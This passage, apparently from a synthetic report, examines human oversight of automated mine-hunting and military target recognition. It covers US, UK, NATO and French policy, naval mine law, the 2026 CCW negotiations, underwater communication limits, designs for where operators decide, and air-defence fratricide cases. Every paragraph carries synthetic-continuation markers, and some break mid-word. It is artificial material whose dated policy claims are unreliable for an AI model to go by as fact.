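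Any measure also has to specify whose reasons the system should follow. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a system can respond perfectly to the reasons of the person nearest to it while failing those of people further away. Mine-hunting software that learns from operators' rejections could spare operators false alarms but miss mines that the commander wanted found. Kozlovski argues that relevant reasons do not always favour one choice. Two competent commanders could disagree about whether another day's search is worth the delay, so a test cannot simply mark one of them wrong.

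A test can still establish what each of them knew. Before a search, a navy could ask the commander what share of mines the software will find on that seabed, then compare the answer with the software's results on dummy mines laid there. A commander who expects the software to find 90 per cent when it finds 67 cannot judge whether the channel is safe.

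## What military directives and international law require

Armed forces wrote rules for autonomous weapons before anyone had agreed on what human control means. The rules that apply to a mine-hunting vehicle depend mostly on whether it carries explosives and who picks the object it destroys.

### The American directive

The US Department of Defense issued the country's first policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (*Autonomy in Weapon Systems*), in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. According to Breaking Defense, the revision added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group, but no major new limits on developing such weapons.

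A third edition of the directive is due. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. In July the legal website Just Security described the update as pending. The deadline passed on 3 September, but as of early December the 2023 edition still appeared to be the latest public version.

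The directive classifies weapons by whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It counts as autonomous even if a supervisor can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may search for targets, show them to the operator and home in on the chosen one. The first three levels of Sharkey's five-level scale are therefore semi-autonomous, and the last two are autonomous.

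Designers of both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Realistic tests must show that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, which in mine disposal would include one who sinks decoys. The weapon must finish its task within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request operator input. Trained operators must be able to understand its displays and switch its functions on and off. Engineers must retest the safety features after a software change, which would include retraining a model on an armed vehicle.

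Most autonomous weapons also need approval from a group of senior officials, once before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or uncrewed vehicles against incoming objects such as missiles. The deputy secretary can waive this approval when the military need is urgent, but cannot waive the separate legal review.

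The directive excludes some equipment, including unarmed platforms, munitions that an operator guides by hand, and mines. The exclusion for mines covers those that American forces lay and does not exempt weapons that target mines.

The Federation of American Scientists noted in 2012 that the directive was meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that nobody meant to attack. Blowing up a pipeline valve mistaken for a mine would be an unintended engagement, but leaving a Manta mine in the channel would not, because no force is used.

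### Judgment and control compared

The American phrase sets no minimum level of human judgment. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of Congress, explains that officials regard "appropriate" as flexible because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgment in this sense requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. They can make all these decisions before launch and need not control the weapon manually.

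Meaningful human control, as Article 36 defines it, requires more of the person at the time of the attack than the American standard does. A commander who studies good test results from a similar seabed, then sends an armed vehicle to destroy every mine within a marked square, could satisfy the American standard. Article 36 would object that nobody knew which objects the vehicle would attack or why it would choose them.

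The directive also applies mainly to a weapon's design, while Article 36's standard applies to each attack. A weapon can comply with the directive by giving operators the means to exercise judgment. Only a general duty to use the weapon with appropriate care covers whether a tired operator does so. Under Article 36's standard, a well-designed display does not help if the operator approves contacts without looking at them.

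In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States argued that the aim should be for weapons to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and that closer manual control does not always achieve this. For example, a homing charge may hit a mine more reliably than one that a person steers through murky water. The American phrase is also so flexible that it is unlikely to rule out any weapon already in service, including ship-defence guns that fire too quickly for anyone to approve each shot. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

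For mine hunting, "judgment" is in some ways a more useful word than "control", because the commander's hardest decision, how much risk to accept, has little to do with steering a vehicle. Good judgment depends on evidence about how well the software works, but the directive's testing rules do not apply to an unarmed sonar vehicle.

### British, NATO and French policy

British policy since 2022 has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can be real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which covers AI across the ministry's work, whether or not it is part of a weapon. JSP 936 requires project teams to assess ethical risks and defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for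 AI.

JSP 936 applies to the recognition software itself, so it covers a program on an unarmed British vehicle, and the Royal Navy cannot avoid it by putting the explosive on a different vehicle. Directive 3000.09 does not cover the equivalent American program, although other Pentagon policies on AI and testing do.

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Reliability may matter most in mine hunting. Each application should have a well-defined use, and its users should test it for that use throughout its life. Testing a model only on sandy seabeds does not show that it is reliable on rocky ones. Governability includes being able to notice unintended effects and switch the system off. The principles do not specify a detection probability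 or a minimum role for an operator, so each navy has to turn them into specific requirements.

France mainly distinguishes between fully and partly autonomous lethal weapons. Its defence ethics committee concluded in 2021 that the country should reject the former but could accept the latter if commanders kept control of their rules and limits. The committee was chiefly concerned with machines making decisions about killing. A disposal vehicle that attacks objects on the seabed fits neither category neatly, although its explosion could kill a diver.

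### Which mine-hunting systems count as weapons

The table applies the wording of Directive 3000.09 to equipment for hunting mines. It assumes that a disposal charge is a weapon.

| System | Status under the directive | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar vehicle with ATR but no explosive | Excluded as an unarmed platform | No |
| Charge that an operator steers through a cable | Excluded as a manually guided munition | No |
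| Charge that homes on a contact an operator chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Vehicle that searches, then asks before each explosion | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Vehicle that finds and destroys mines by itself | Autonomous | Yes |

It would be safer for a navy to treat an armed vehicle as a weapon and ask for an exemption than to argue that its charge is only a tool, like the explosives that engineers use to remove an obstacle. Calling the charge a tool is fair when the navy is clearing old mines in peacetime. In war, however, the charge destroys an enemy's military equipment, and the same vehicle might be able to attack a ship at anchor.

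Splitting the work between vehicles makes it harder to decide what counts as an autonomous weapon system. An unarmed vehicle might find a contact and send its position to an armed one, which goes only where it is sent and destroys the contact. Together they select and engage a target with no operator involved, so they ought to count as one such system. CSIS argues more broadly for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. In mine hunting, that could bring ATR on an unarmed vehicle under the directive's testing rules. It could also bring in much ordinary surveillance software, which is a reason to limit the idea to programs that pass targets directly to a weapon.

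Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". A government might review a sonar vehicle as part of a new method of finding targets, even though the vehicle is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own rules require legal reviews of weapons.

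These rules still apply when a vehicle's target is a munition. The directive has special provisions for "materiel" targets, which would be unnecessary if it covered only attacks on people. One provision exempts certain supervised weapons from senior review when they defend against sudden attacks. A mine on the bottom usually leaves time to ask an operator, so this exemption may not cover destroying it, even if a navy considers that defensive.

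The moral stakes are lower when the target is a mine. ICRC (2026), a working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to military objectives by nature. An enemy mine is clearly a military objective by nature, whereas a truck becomes one only through its use. An autonomous vehicle that destroyed only mines would meet both conditions.

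No real vehicle can be guaranteed to hit only mines and harm no one. In Hormuz, a vehicle that blew up every mine-like object would mostly have attacked objects with no military purpose, and it could have injured people in a fishing boat overhead. The case for looser rules is therefore much stronger when a camera has already identified the target than when the vehicle has only a sonar contact.

### The law on mines themselves

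Naval mines are subject to older and, in some respects, looser rules than the machines that remove them. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 followed the Russo-Japanese War, in which drifting mines kept sinking neutral ships. It prohibits unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the minelayer loses control of them. Anchored contact mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose. States may not lay contact mines off an enemy's coast solely to stop commercial shipping. They must take every possible precaution to protect peaceful ships, announce the danger areas as soon as military needs allow, and do their utmost to remove their mines when the war ends.

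The convention covers only contact mines, since influence mines came later, and it binds the states fighting a war only if all of them have joined it. Lawyers therefore rely heavily on customary law, which binds states because of their general practice. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had breached customary humanitarian law by laying mines in Nicaraguan waters without warning shipping.

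The San Remo Manual of 1994, a restatement of naval law by an international group of experts, applies similar rules to all sea mines. Whoever lays them must record their positions and make sure they become harmless if control is lost. Mining must not block passage through an international strait unless ships have a safe and convenient alternative route. The US Naval War College published a newer restatement, the Newport Manual, in 2023. Like the San Remo Manual, it is not a treaty, and it treats sea mines as lawful weapons that states may use only within limits.

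Clearing mines can break the law as well. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The Royal Navy returned three weeks later and swept the channel without Albania's consent. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, but it also ruled that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty. An uncrewed vehicle could break the same rule by clearing mines in another state's waters without consent, even with an excellent operator.

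Influence mines also matter to the debate about autonomy because nobody approves the particular ship that sets one off, and the person who laid the mine may be hundreds of miles away or dead. Such a mine appears to meet the American definition of an autonomous weapon, which is one that selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. Some lawyers conclude that navies have used autonomous weapons for about a century, and that states have coped by regulating them.

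If a mine's simple trigger and a neural network can both attack the wrong ship with nobody watching, the complexity of the calculation is a poor reason to regulate only the network. One objection is that a mine selects nothing, because it reacts to a signal as a tripwire does, while the minelayer chooses the place and the kind of ship. But recognition software also reacts to a signal according to settings that people gave it.

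A better reply is that influence mines are autonomous, but their long use does not show that they are acceptable. Most states have banned anti-personnel landmines, which are also simple devices that nobody controls once they are laid. When states accepted sea mines, they also accepted duties to warn ships, limit the danger and remove the mines afterwards, and they have often neglected those duties. The precedent therefore supports limits on where and how long an autonomous weapon may act.

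The San Remo Manual requires belligerents to announce that they have laid armed mines unless the mines can detonate only against ships that are military objectives. A navy could claim this exception for a mine with a sufficiently advanced sensor. Outsiders would find it as hard to check that the mine's software can tell a warship from a ferry as to check the detection probability of ATR.

### What states decided in Geneva

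The main UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons. One protocol covers mines but excludes anti-ship mines at sea. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

The expert group on autonomous weapons (GGE) adopted a report on 4 September 2026 after three years of work. At a preparatory meeting the next week, the group's Dutch chair said the report contained a characterisation of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures on risk and accountability (transcript in United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Austria complained that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights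 Watch nevertheless considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The CCW's Review Conference had to decide in November whether to begin those negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Over the conference's last two days, the proposed "protocol" became a "framework protocol" and then merely an "instrument". At about two in the morning on 21 November, delegates were still considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and both were gone by half past three. Løvold favours a treaty and considers the result a failure.

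The final decision gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will not decide whether it should be binding until it has been drafted. The Swiss president of the conference called the decision a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the conference required consensus, so they could not override the opposition.

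The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia told the September meeting that existing law applies to weapons that use AI and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. China welcomed the expert report and supported developing new rules by consensus. But a 2022 Chinese paper applied the label "unacceptable" only to weapons with an extreme combination of features, one of which is that nobody can stop them once they have started. A disposal vehicle that an operator could recall would not meet that description.

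### Whether the UN text would cover mine disposal

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, indicates how broad the scope of such an instrument might be. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Despite the word "lethal", a system qualifies even if it only damages or destroys objects. It also qualifies if a person has set the target's parameters, such as "any round object about a metre across". An armed vehicle that found and destroyed mines by itself would therefore qualify, but an unarmed sonar vehicle would not.

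The group changed the wording before adopting its report, but the chair's explanation supports the same reading. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose. The group had considered tests based on purpose but had not adopted them. A navy therefore could not place its vehicle outside the text by calling it a clearance tool.

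The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets, which the people planning an attack choose, and a class of targets, from which the system chooses. If an operator reviews the sonar images and sends a vehicle to destroy six listed contacts, those contacts are a specific group. If the order is to destroy all the Manta mines in a channel, the targets are a class, because the vehicle has to decide which objects are Mantas.

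Under the December draft, a vehicle that chose its own targets would need limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of explosions. It could attack only military objects, and someone would have to be able to deactivate it in time unless it could disable itself. Searching a defined area of seabed makes some of these requirements easy to meet. The draft would also prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. A program that learned from rejected contacts and raised its own threshold at sea could break that rule.

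The draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" for the human role. This combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the campaigners' term, and leaves out "meaningful". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed a side event in September about "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". The Red Cross still uses "meaningful human control". Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that its references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

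An influence mine also seems to fit the draft's description, which would surprise navies that have never treated mines as part of this debate. The draft leaves room to exclude certain types of system, so states could ask in 2027 or 2028 to exclude their mines and mine disposal vehicles. An exclusion for any vehicle "intended for clearance" would depend on the vehicle's purpose, a test the group declined to adopt. An exclusion for vehicles that can attack only stationary objects on the seabed, after a camera has identified them, would be easier to verify and harder to extend to other weapons.

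## Human decisions when the vehicle is out of contact

A rule that an operator must approve a detonation, or be able to cancel it, works only if messages can reach the vehicle. Submerged vehicles are out of contact for much of a mission. A navy therefore has to choose which decisions can wait for a person and which the vehicle will make alone.

### Links through water

Radio fails under water because seawater conducts electricity. A radio wave drives small currents in the water, which turn the wave's energy into heat. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) puts the conductivity of seawater at about 4 siemens per metre. At that value, a wave with a frequency of *f* hertz falls to 37 per cent of its strength over a distance of roughly

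250 / √*f* metres

In seawater, a 1-megahertz radio wave falls to about 37% of its strength every 25 centimetres, so less than one part in 20,000 remains after two and a half metres. At 10 kilohertz, a wave travels ten times as far for the same loss, but this frequency carries very little data and needs a large antenna.

Sound travels much farther, but slowly. *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity* (2026) gives a delay of about 0.67 seconds per kilometre. Water absorbs high frequencies faster than low ones, so a long-range link must use low frequencies, which carry fewer bits per second. Sound also bounces off the surface, the bottom and rocks, and the late echoes can garble the message.

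The table's typical figures for sound come from *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024), and those for light and cable come from *Towards Real-Time Interpolation for Enhanced AUV Deep Sea Mapping* (2025).

| Link | Data rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Sound below 10 kHz | Tens to hundreds of bits per second | Longest |
| Sound at 10–100 kHz | Thousands of bits per second | A few kilometres |
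| Sound above 100 kHz | Up to hundreds of thousands of bits per second | Tens to hundreds of metres |
| Light | About 100 million bits per second | 100 metres, less in murky water |
| Fibre-optic cable | Up to 10 trillion bits per second | 10 kilometres |

A cable can carry live video, but it ties the vehicle to a ship or boat and can snag. A vehicle without a cable can surface and use ordinary radio. If it climbs and dives at half a metre a second, the trip from a depth of 60 metres takes two minutes each way. At the surface, an enemy may see the vehicle or jam its signal.

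An uncrewed relay boat can save the vehicle from having to surface to communicate. The boat stays nearby, picks up the vehicle's acoustic messages and passes them on by radio. Because the messages travel only a short distance through the water, the link can be faster. However, according to *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity*, researchers have hardly studied how well such relays work in real seas.

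The delay matters most for steering. If the operator is five kilometres away, an acoustic signal and its reply take nearly seven seconds, and a vehicle moving at three knots travels about ten metres in that time. An operator can approve or refuse an explosion over such a link, but cannot steer a charge through the last few metres to a mine.

### Nine minutes for one patch

An image patch of 256 by 256 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, contains 524,288 bits. The vehicle would take almost nine minutes to send it to the operator at 1,000 bits per second, or 52 seconds at 10,000 bits per second.

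In the earlier example of a 20-square-kilometre channel, the software reported 89 contacts at the middle threshold. Sending all their patches at the slower rate would take 13 hours. The 277 contacts at the low threshold would take 40 hours, about as long as the survey itself. Sending the complete images from a single hour of searching would take nearly three weeks.

A message containing only a contact's position, label and score might need 100 bits, which take a tenth of a second to send at 1,000 bits per second. A poor link can therefore easily carry the software's conclusions, but not the evidence an operator would need to check them.

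Compression shortens the time needed to send the evidence. Methods that preserve every pixel save little because sonar images are full of speckle, a nearly random grain, but methods that discard detail save much more. If such a method shrinks each patch to a twentieth of its file size, sending one patch takes 26 seconds and sending all 89 takes about 40 minutes.

Reducing the data in an image patch removes some of what the operator needs to judge the contact. Downsampling the patch to half its width and height cuts the data to a quarter, but a Manta mine that was 20 pixels across is then only ten. Cropping the patch to its middle quarter cuts the data by the same amount and keeps the mine at full resolution, but it removes the surrounding seabed, which the operator needs to rule out sand ripples.

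*Self-Supervised Compression and Artifact Correction for Streaming Underwater Imaging Sonar* (2025) presents a method that learns to compress and clean up sonar video while preserving small, concealed objects, as its design intends. The method scored 0.77 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical images, a 40 per cent improvement on earlier cleaning methods of its type. This score is an average over whole images, so it is a poor measure of whether the edge of one shadow survived. A method that rebuilds images from patterns it has learned could also make an unfamiliar mine look like something common. A navy could test for this by having operators classify the same contacts before and after compression.

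The vehicle can also send a rough version of each patch first and the full patch on request. If the operator is unsure about nine of the 89 contacts, sending their full patches adds about 80 minutes at 1,000 bits per second. The whole exchange takes two hours instead of 13.

### Whether poor links rule out control

In *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain* (2025), Albrecht, Braun and colleagues, most of them at the German Aerospace Center, argue that limits on communication help to make meaningful human control unworkable for some uses of AI at sea. They write mainly about autonomous ships but say that communication is hardest with underwater vehicles.

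Their first premise is that an operator has control only if they are closely involved in the system's decisions and have the expertise to judge them. They value control because it keeps someone responsible for harm, and they say no one has developed another answer to responsibility gaps. A commander who decides only when and how to use a system does not have control in their sense.

The requirement for expertise is hard to dispute, since an operator who cannot assess a contact adds nothing by approving it. The requirement for close involvement is less clear. Albrecht and colleagues ask for a person in all "ethically weighty" decisions, but in discussing underwater links they ask whether a person can supervise every decision cycle. A mine-hunting vehicle adjusts its depth and heading thousands of times, and hardly any of those adjustments matter morally. Requiring a person only for the ethically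 weighty decisions is more plausible, and is much easier to do over a poor link.

The second premise is that underwater links prevent close human involvement. Albrecht and colleagues are right that these links are slow, but a slow link keeps a person out of a decision only when the decision cannot wait. A mine on the bottom will normally still be there in an hour, but a mine drifting in a one-knot current will have moved nearly two kilometres, so an operator might approve an explosion where there is no longer a mine.

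The third premise is that bringing people back removes the benefit of autonomy. Navies and companies introduce autonomous systems to gain speed, accuracy or safety by taking people out of the task. On this argument, operators slow the system down if they check each decision properly, and they lose real control if they try to keep pace with it. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that meaningful human control no longer applies wherever removing the operator is itself an advantage.

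The main safety benefit in mine hunting comes from keeping people out of the minefield. This does not require removing them from decisions, because an operator can make those from a control room several miles away. The delay depends on what the operator has to approve. If a vehicle waits 15 minutes for each answer, approving the destruction of 11 mines adds less than three hours to a 40-hour survey, while waiting at each of 89 contacts would add about 22 hours. Delay is therefore a fairly strong argument against requiring approval for every contact, but a weak one against requiring it for every explosion.

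A vehicle can search alone and then wait for approval before it destroys anything. This answers much of the argument, but Albrecht and colleagues already accept a similar arrangement. They endorse decision support, in which software helps a person decide, and "human-AI teaming", in which software takes over the parts of a task that are not ethically critical. They rule out meaningful control only over highly autonomous systems, which they think are unjustifiable where responsibility is essential.

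The remaining difficulty is in the search, because approving detonations does not help find mines that the software misses. A person can still find them in the recorded images before the commander opens the channel, if the vehicle kept every image. For missed mines, a fast link matters less than complete recordings and enough time to review them.

Albrecht and colleagues also allow other forms of oversight where the ethical stakes are lower and tests clearly show that a system is safe. They quote the European Commission's guidelines, which call for more extensive testing when there is less human oversight. Recognition software used on an unfamiliar seabed has seldom undergone such testing.

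### Four places for the decision

The table compares four designs by where a person decides. A navy can combine them, for example by reviewing the survey after recovery and then requiring approval for each explosion.

| Design | Speed | What the person knows | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review after recovery | Slowest, because the crew acts only once the vehicle is back | Everything the sonar recorded, given time to look | The search continues, but losing the vehicle loses the data |
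| Patches sent during the mission | Seconds to minutes per contact | Small, often compressed pictures of what the software chose | The vehicle stores the patches for later review |
| Approval only before neutralisation | Full speed while searching, then a wait at each target | A close view of one object, but nothing about missed mines | The vehicle holds or leaves, and the mine remains |
| Search and destroy within limits set beforehand | Fastest | Test results and limits beforehand, a log afterwards | The vehicle continues, and nobody can recall it |

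When a crew reviews images only after recovering the vehicle, longer missions delay the review. Military Technologies' *Royal Navy orders REMUS 620 underwater drones for minehunting* (2026) reports that the British Ministry of Defence expects its new vehicle to operate for up to 110 hours on one mission. If the crew reviewed nothing until the end of a mission that long, the first images would be more than four days old. The vehicle may also never return. Stephen N R's *Iran claims US underwater drone seizure* reports that in September 2026 Iran claimed to have seized an American REMUS 600 in the Strait of Hormuz. A crew that loses a vehicle has to repeat any part of the search for which it has not received the data.

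Sending patches during the mission lets the vehicle take another look at a doubtful object on the same dive. It does not save the operator time, since checking 89 contacts takes about 45 minutes either way. The main danger is in how the software treats a contact when no reply arrives. The vehicle should keep that contact on its list, and the survey record should distinguish contacts that an operator rejected from those that nobody reviewed.

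An operator needs a good picture to judge a request for approval. An uncompressed black-and-white photograph of 640 by 480 pixels takes 41 minutes to send at 1,000 bits per second, or about two minutes if compressed to a twentieth of the size. The approval should also expire. If an operator approves an explosion at noon and the vehicle loses contact and acts at one o'clock, a fishing boat may have anchored overhead by then.

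Only the search-and-destroy design can clear mines with no communications link, which makes it attractive where an enemy is jamming signals. A commander could reduce the risk by closing the area to ships and divers and limiting the vehicle to a few hours and a few charges. The vehicle could also check each object with a second sensor. *Underwater object classification combining SAS and transferred optical-to-SAS Imagery* (2023) describes a vehicle that finds an object by sonar and then photographs it. Its program recognises Manta mines, cylinders and natural objects, and labels the object unknown when the two images do not match, which could prevent some needless explosions.

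Engineers could program such a vehicle to stop if it received no signal for an hour. This would restore some control, but an enemy could then halt the clearance by jamming the link. Waiting for approval has the same weakness. For mines on the seabed, that weakness is usually worth accepting, because a delay leaves the channel closed, while a mistaken explosion may kill someone.

### Where navies put the decision now

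Royal Navy personnel review an uncrewed vehicle's data after recovering it, and they directly control the explosion that destroys a mine. Lieutenant Commander Darren Cooper, who commands one of the navy's mine warfare squadrons, described the sequence in Forces News' *From North Sea oil rigs to sea mines*. A vehicle that detects a suspicious object returns so that people can analyse its data. If they suspect a mine, they send an uncrewed boat carrying a small submersible, which identifies the object by camera and sonar and then destroys it with an explosive charge. Forces News calls the submersibles autonomous in its summary but remote-controlled in the article, and "remote-controlled" fits Cooper's account better.

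In 2026, British divers trained on a similar vehicle, the Defender, before a possible mission to Hormuz. The Defender attaches a charge directly to the mine, and a separate system fires the charge from a safe distance (Schuler, 2026, *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape*). The navy considers the vehicle particularly effective against buoyant mines just below the surface.

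The Franco-British programme avoids much of the communication problem by towing its sonar. DE&S's *Autonomous Mine-Hunting Systems*, a page from the British defence procurement organisation, lists an uncrewed surface vessel, a towed sonar and a portable operations centre, and states that operators can detect and neutralise mines from miles away. A cable can carry the sonar data to the boat, which can relay them by radio. Operators could then review far more than a few patches while the search continues, unless an enemy jams the radio.

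Thales, which makes the system, told Defense News that its autonomous functions include navigating the boats and deploying and operating their equipment, while a remotely operated vehicle neutralises the mines (Ruitenberg, 2024, *France, UK embrace fully drone-based naval mine hunting with new tech*). The company also claims that its sonar, which views each object from several angles, is very efficient at reducing false alarms, but the article gives no rate. France is adding eight free-swimming vehicles between 2028 and 2030. Each can work for ten hours, so its crew would see the complete data far sooner than after a 110-hour mission.

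In the Belgian and Dutch navies, a person also controls the detonation, because the identification and disposal vehicles are both remotely operated. This does not determine how much of the survey data a person reviews.

The United States is buying towed equipment too. In November 2026 Thales announced a $53.9 million navy contract for two mine-hunting modules with a towed synthetic aperture sonar. The company release, Seapower Magazine's *Thales selected to deliver next-generation mine-hunting capability for the U.S. Navy* (2026), claims that the recognition software will let sailors classify contacts faster and with more certainty. It describes remote neutralisation as a future capability, so for now other equipment must destroy the mines.

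For disposal, the US Navy has explicitly asked for the third design. The Defense Innovation Unit's *MCM Modernization Prize Challenge*, a call for proposals from May 2026, accepted vehicles that were "fully autonomous or tethered" but required an operator's approval before a vehicle neutralised a mine. Vehicles had to send their requests over degraded, encrypted links and should need no more than three operator decisions "per track". The notice also uses "track" for the three parts of the competition, so it is unclear whether the limit applies to each object or to a whole mission. Three decisions may be enough for one object, because the operator could ask for another view before approving, but a limit of three for a whole minefield would make careful approval impossible.

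After an operator approves a target, the outcome still depends on how well the vehicle performs. In its call, the navy preferred vehicles with at least a 60 per cent chance of finding a bottom mine again and a 70 per cent chance of destroying it. If the second figure applies only to mines the vehicle has found, a vehicle that just met both would destroy 42 per cent of its assigned mines on the first attempt, even if the operator made no mistakes. Ceder (2026) reported in *Navy selects 3 companies to develop mine countermeasure technology* that three companies won prizes after tests on the water.

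Bedrock Ocean Exploration, a commercial survey company, announced the clearest example of the second design in November 2026. According to its release, which Seapower Magazine (2026) carried under the title *Bedrock Ocean Exploration Launches Onboard Automated Target Recognition with Real-Time Human Review*, recognition software runs on the vehicle after each survey line, usually in less than a minute. The vehicle then surfaces and sends each contact's position and side-scan image ashore, where experts accept, reject or annotate the contact. Bedrock claims the whole process typically takes less than five minutes.

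Analysts can view each detection with and without the model's interpretation, and they receive summaries of what the vehicle's sensors recorded. These features could help them notice a missed object, depending on how much detail the summaries contain. The company calls its software more accurate and robust but gives no detection probability. Its vehicles must surface to report, which is easier on a civilian survey than off a hostile coast.

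*Fully Automated MCM Missions with Heterogeneous Autonomous Assets During REP(MUS)22 and DYMS22* (Pailhas, Furfaro and colleagues, 2023) describes trials off Portugal in 2022 in which NATO researchers went further towards a search without people. One vehicle surveyed the seabed, ran recognition software on board and sent possible targets to a command system. A second vehicle approached the targets to identify them using a high-resolution sonar with a maximum range of 15 metres. The messages followed a draft standard that has short codes for poor links and allows either a central planner to assign tasks or the vehicles to choose their own.

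The trials did not include neutralisation. Adding an armed vehicle that needed no approval would turn this arrangement into the fourth design, but the results are a reason not to do so yet. An older detector found 28 per cent of the targets, and a newer one found 56 per cent but needed too much computing power to run on the vehicle in real time. Even an operator who approved every explosion would never have received a request about the 44 per cent of targets that the newer detector missed.

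## What mine hunting shows about oversight of other military recognition systems

Mine hunting is one of the easier settings in which to oversee recognition software. A mine on the bottom usually stays where it is, so an operator can ask for a second look and wait hours for it. A camera or a diver then identifies the object before anyone destroys it, and that check does not depend on sonar. The target has nobody aboard, and a false alarm usually wastes only time and a charge. Software that recognises aircraft, vehicles or buildings has fewer of these advantages.

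| | Mine on the bottom | Aircraft or missile | Vehicle seen by radar | Building on a target list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the target stay put? | Usually | No | Only while parked | Yes, but its use can change |
| Time for a second look | Hours or days | Seconds or minutes | Minutes or hours | Often days |
| Separate identification | Camera or diver | Radio query to the aircraft | Drone camera, in clear weather | Newer images, public records |
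| Who may die after a false alarm | Rarely anyone | Aircrew or passengers | People in or near the vehicle | Everyone inside |

The relative harm of the two errors also differs between mine hunting and strikes. In the earlier example, missing a mine was so much worse than inspecting a harmless object that a crew should inspect any contact with more than about a 0.5 per cent chance of being a mine. Suppose that striking the wrong target is nine times as bad as leaving a real one alone. The same rule then permits a strike only when the probability that the target is real exceeds 90 per cent. A program tuned to report almost everything suits a minehunter, but it is dangerous if its reports lead quickly to strikes. The law of armed conflict also forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, however the two errors are weighed.

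### A minute to decide in air defence

An air defence system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can fire at those it classifies as hostile. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued the automated features of 28 such systems and studied four whose failures brought down civilian or friendly aircraft. They found that as designers gave machines more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision. They call the operators' remaining roles "minimal but impossibly complex", because an operator who has done little for hours may suddenly have to spot a mistake in a machine's calculation.

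The American Patriot, a ground-based missile system, is one of the four. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes on radar. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and that the army trained such crews to react quickly and trust the system. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had tracked the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

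Patriot crews, like minehunting crews, had few real targets among many harmless objects. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real threats. A Patriot crew has about a minute to judge each alarm from a display and cannot send a camera to check it, as a minehunting crew can.

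Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control. Operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the system's output. The crew that shot down the Tornado did not meet at least the last two, since the battery was working without its normal links to headquarters and the crew had little time to question anything. A mine-hunting operator normally has time to question the output, but may not know that engineers never tested the software on the type of seabed being searched.

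The study is stronger evidence of how human control fails than of how often, because Bode and Watts chose systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft. One of their cases also shows that people actively in control can still make this mistake. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's data showed the aircraft climbing, but members of the crew believed it was descending towards them.

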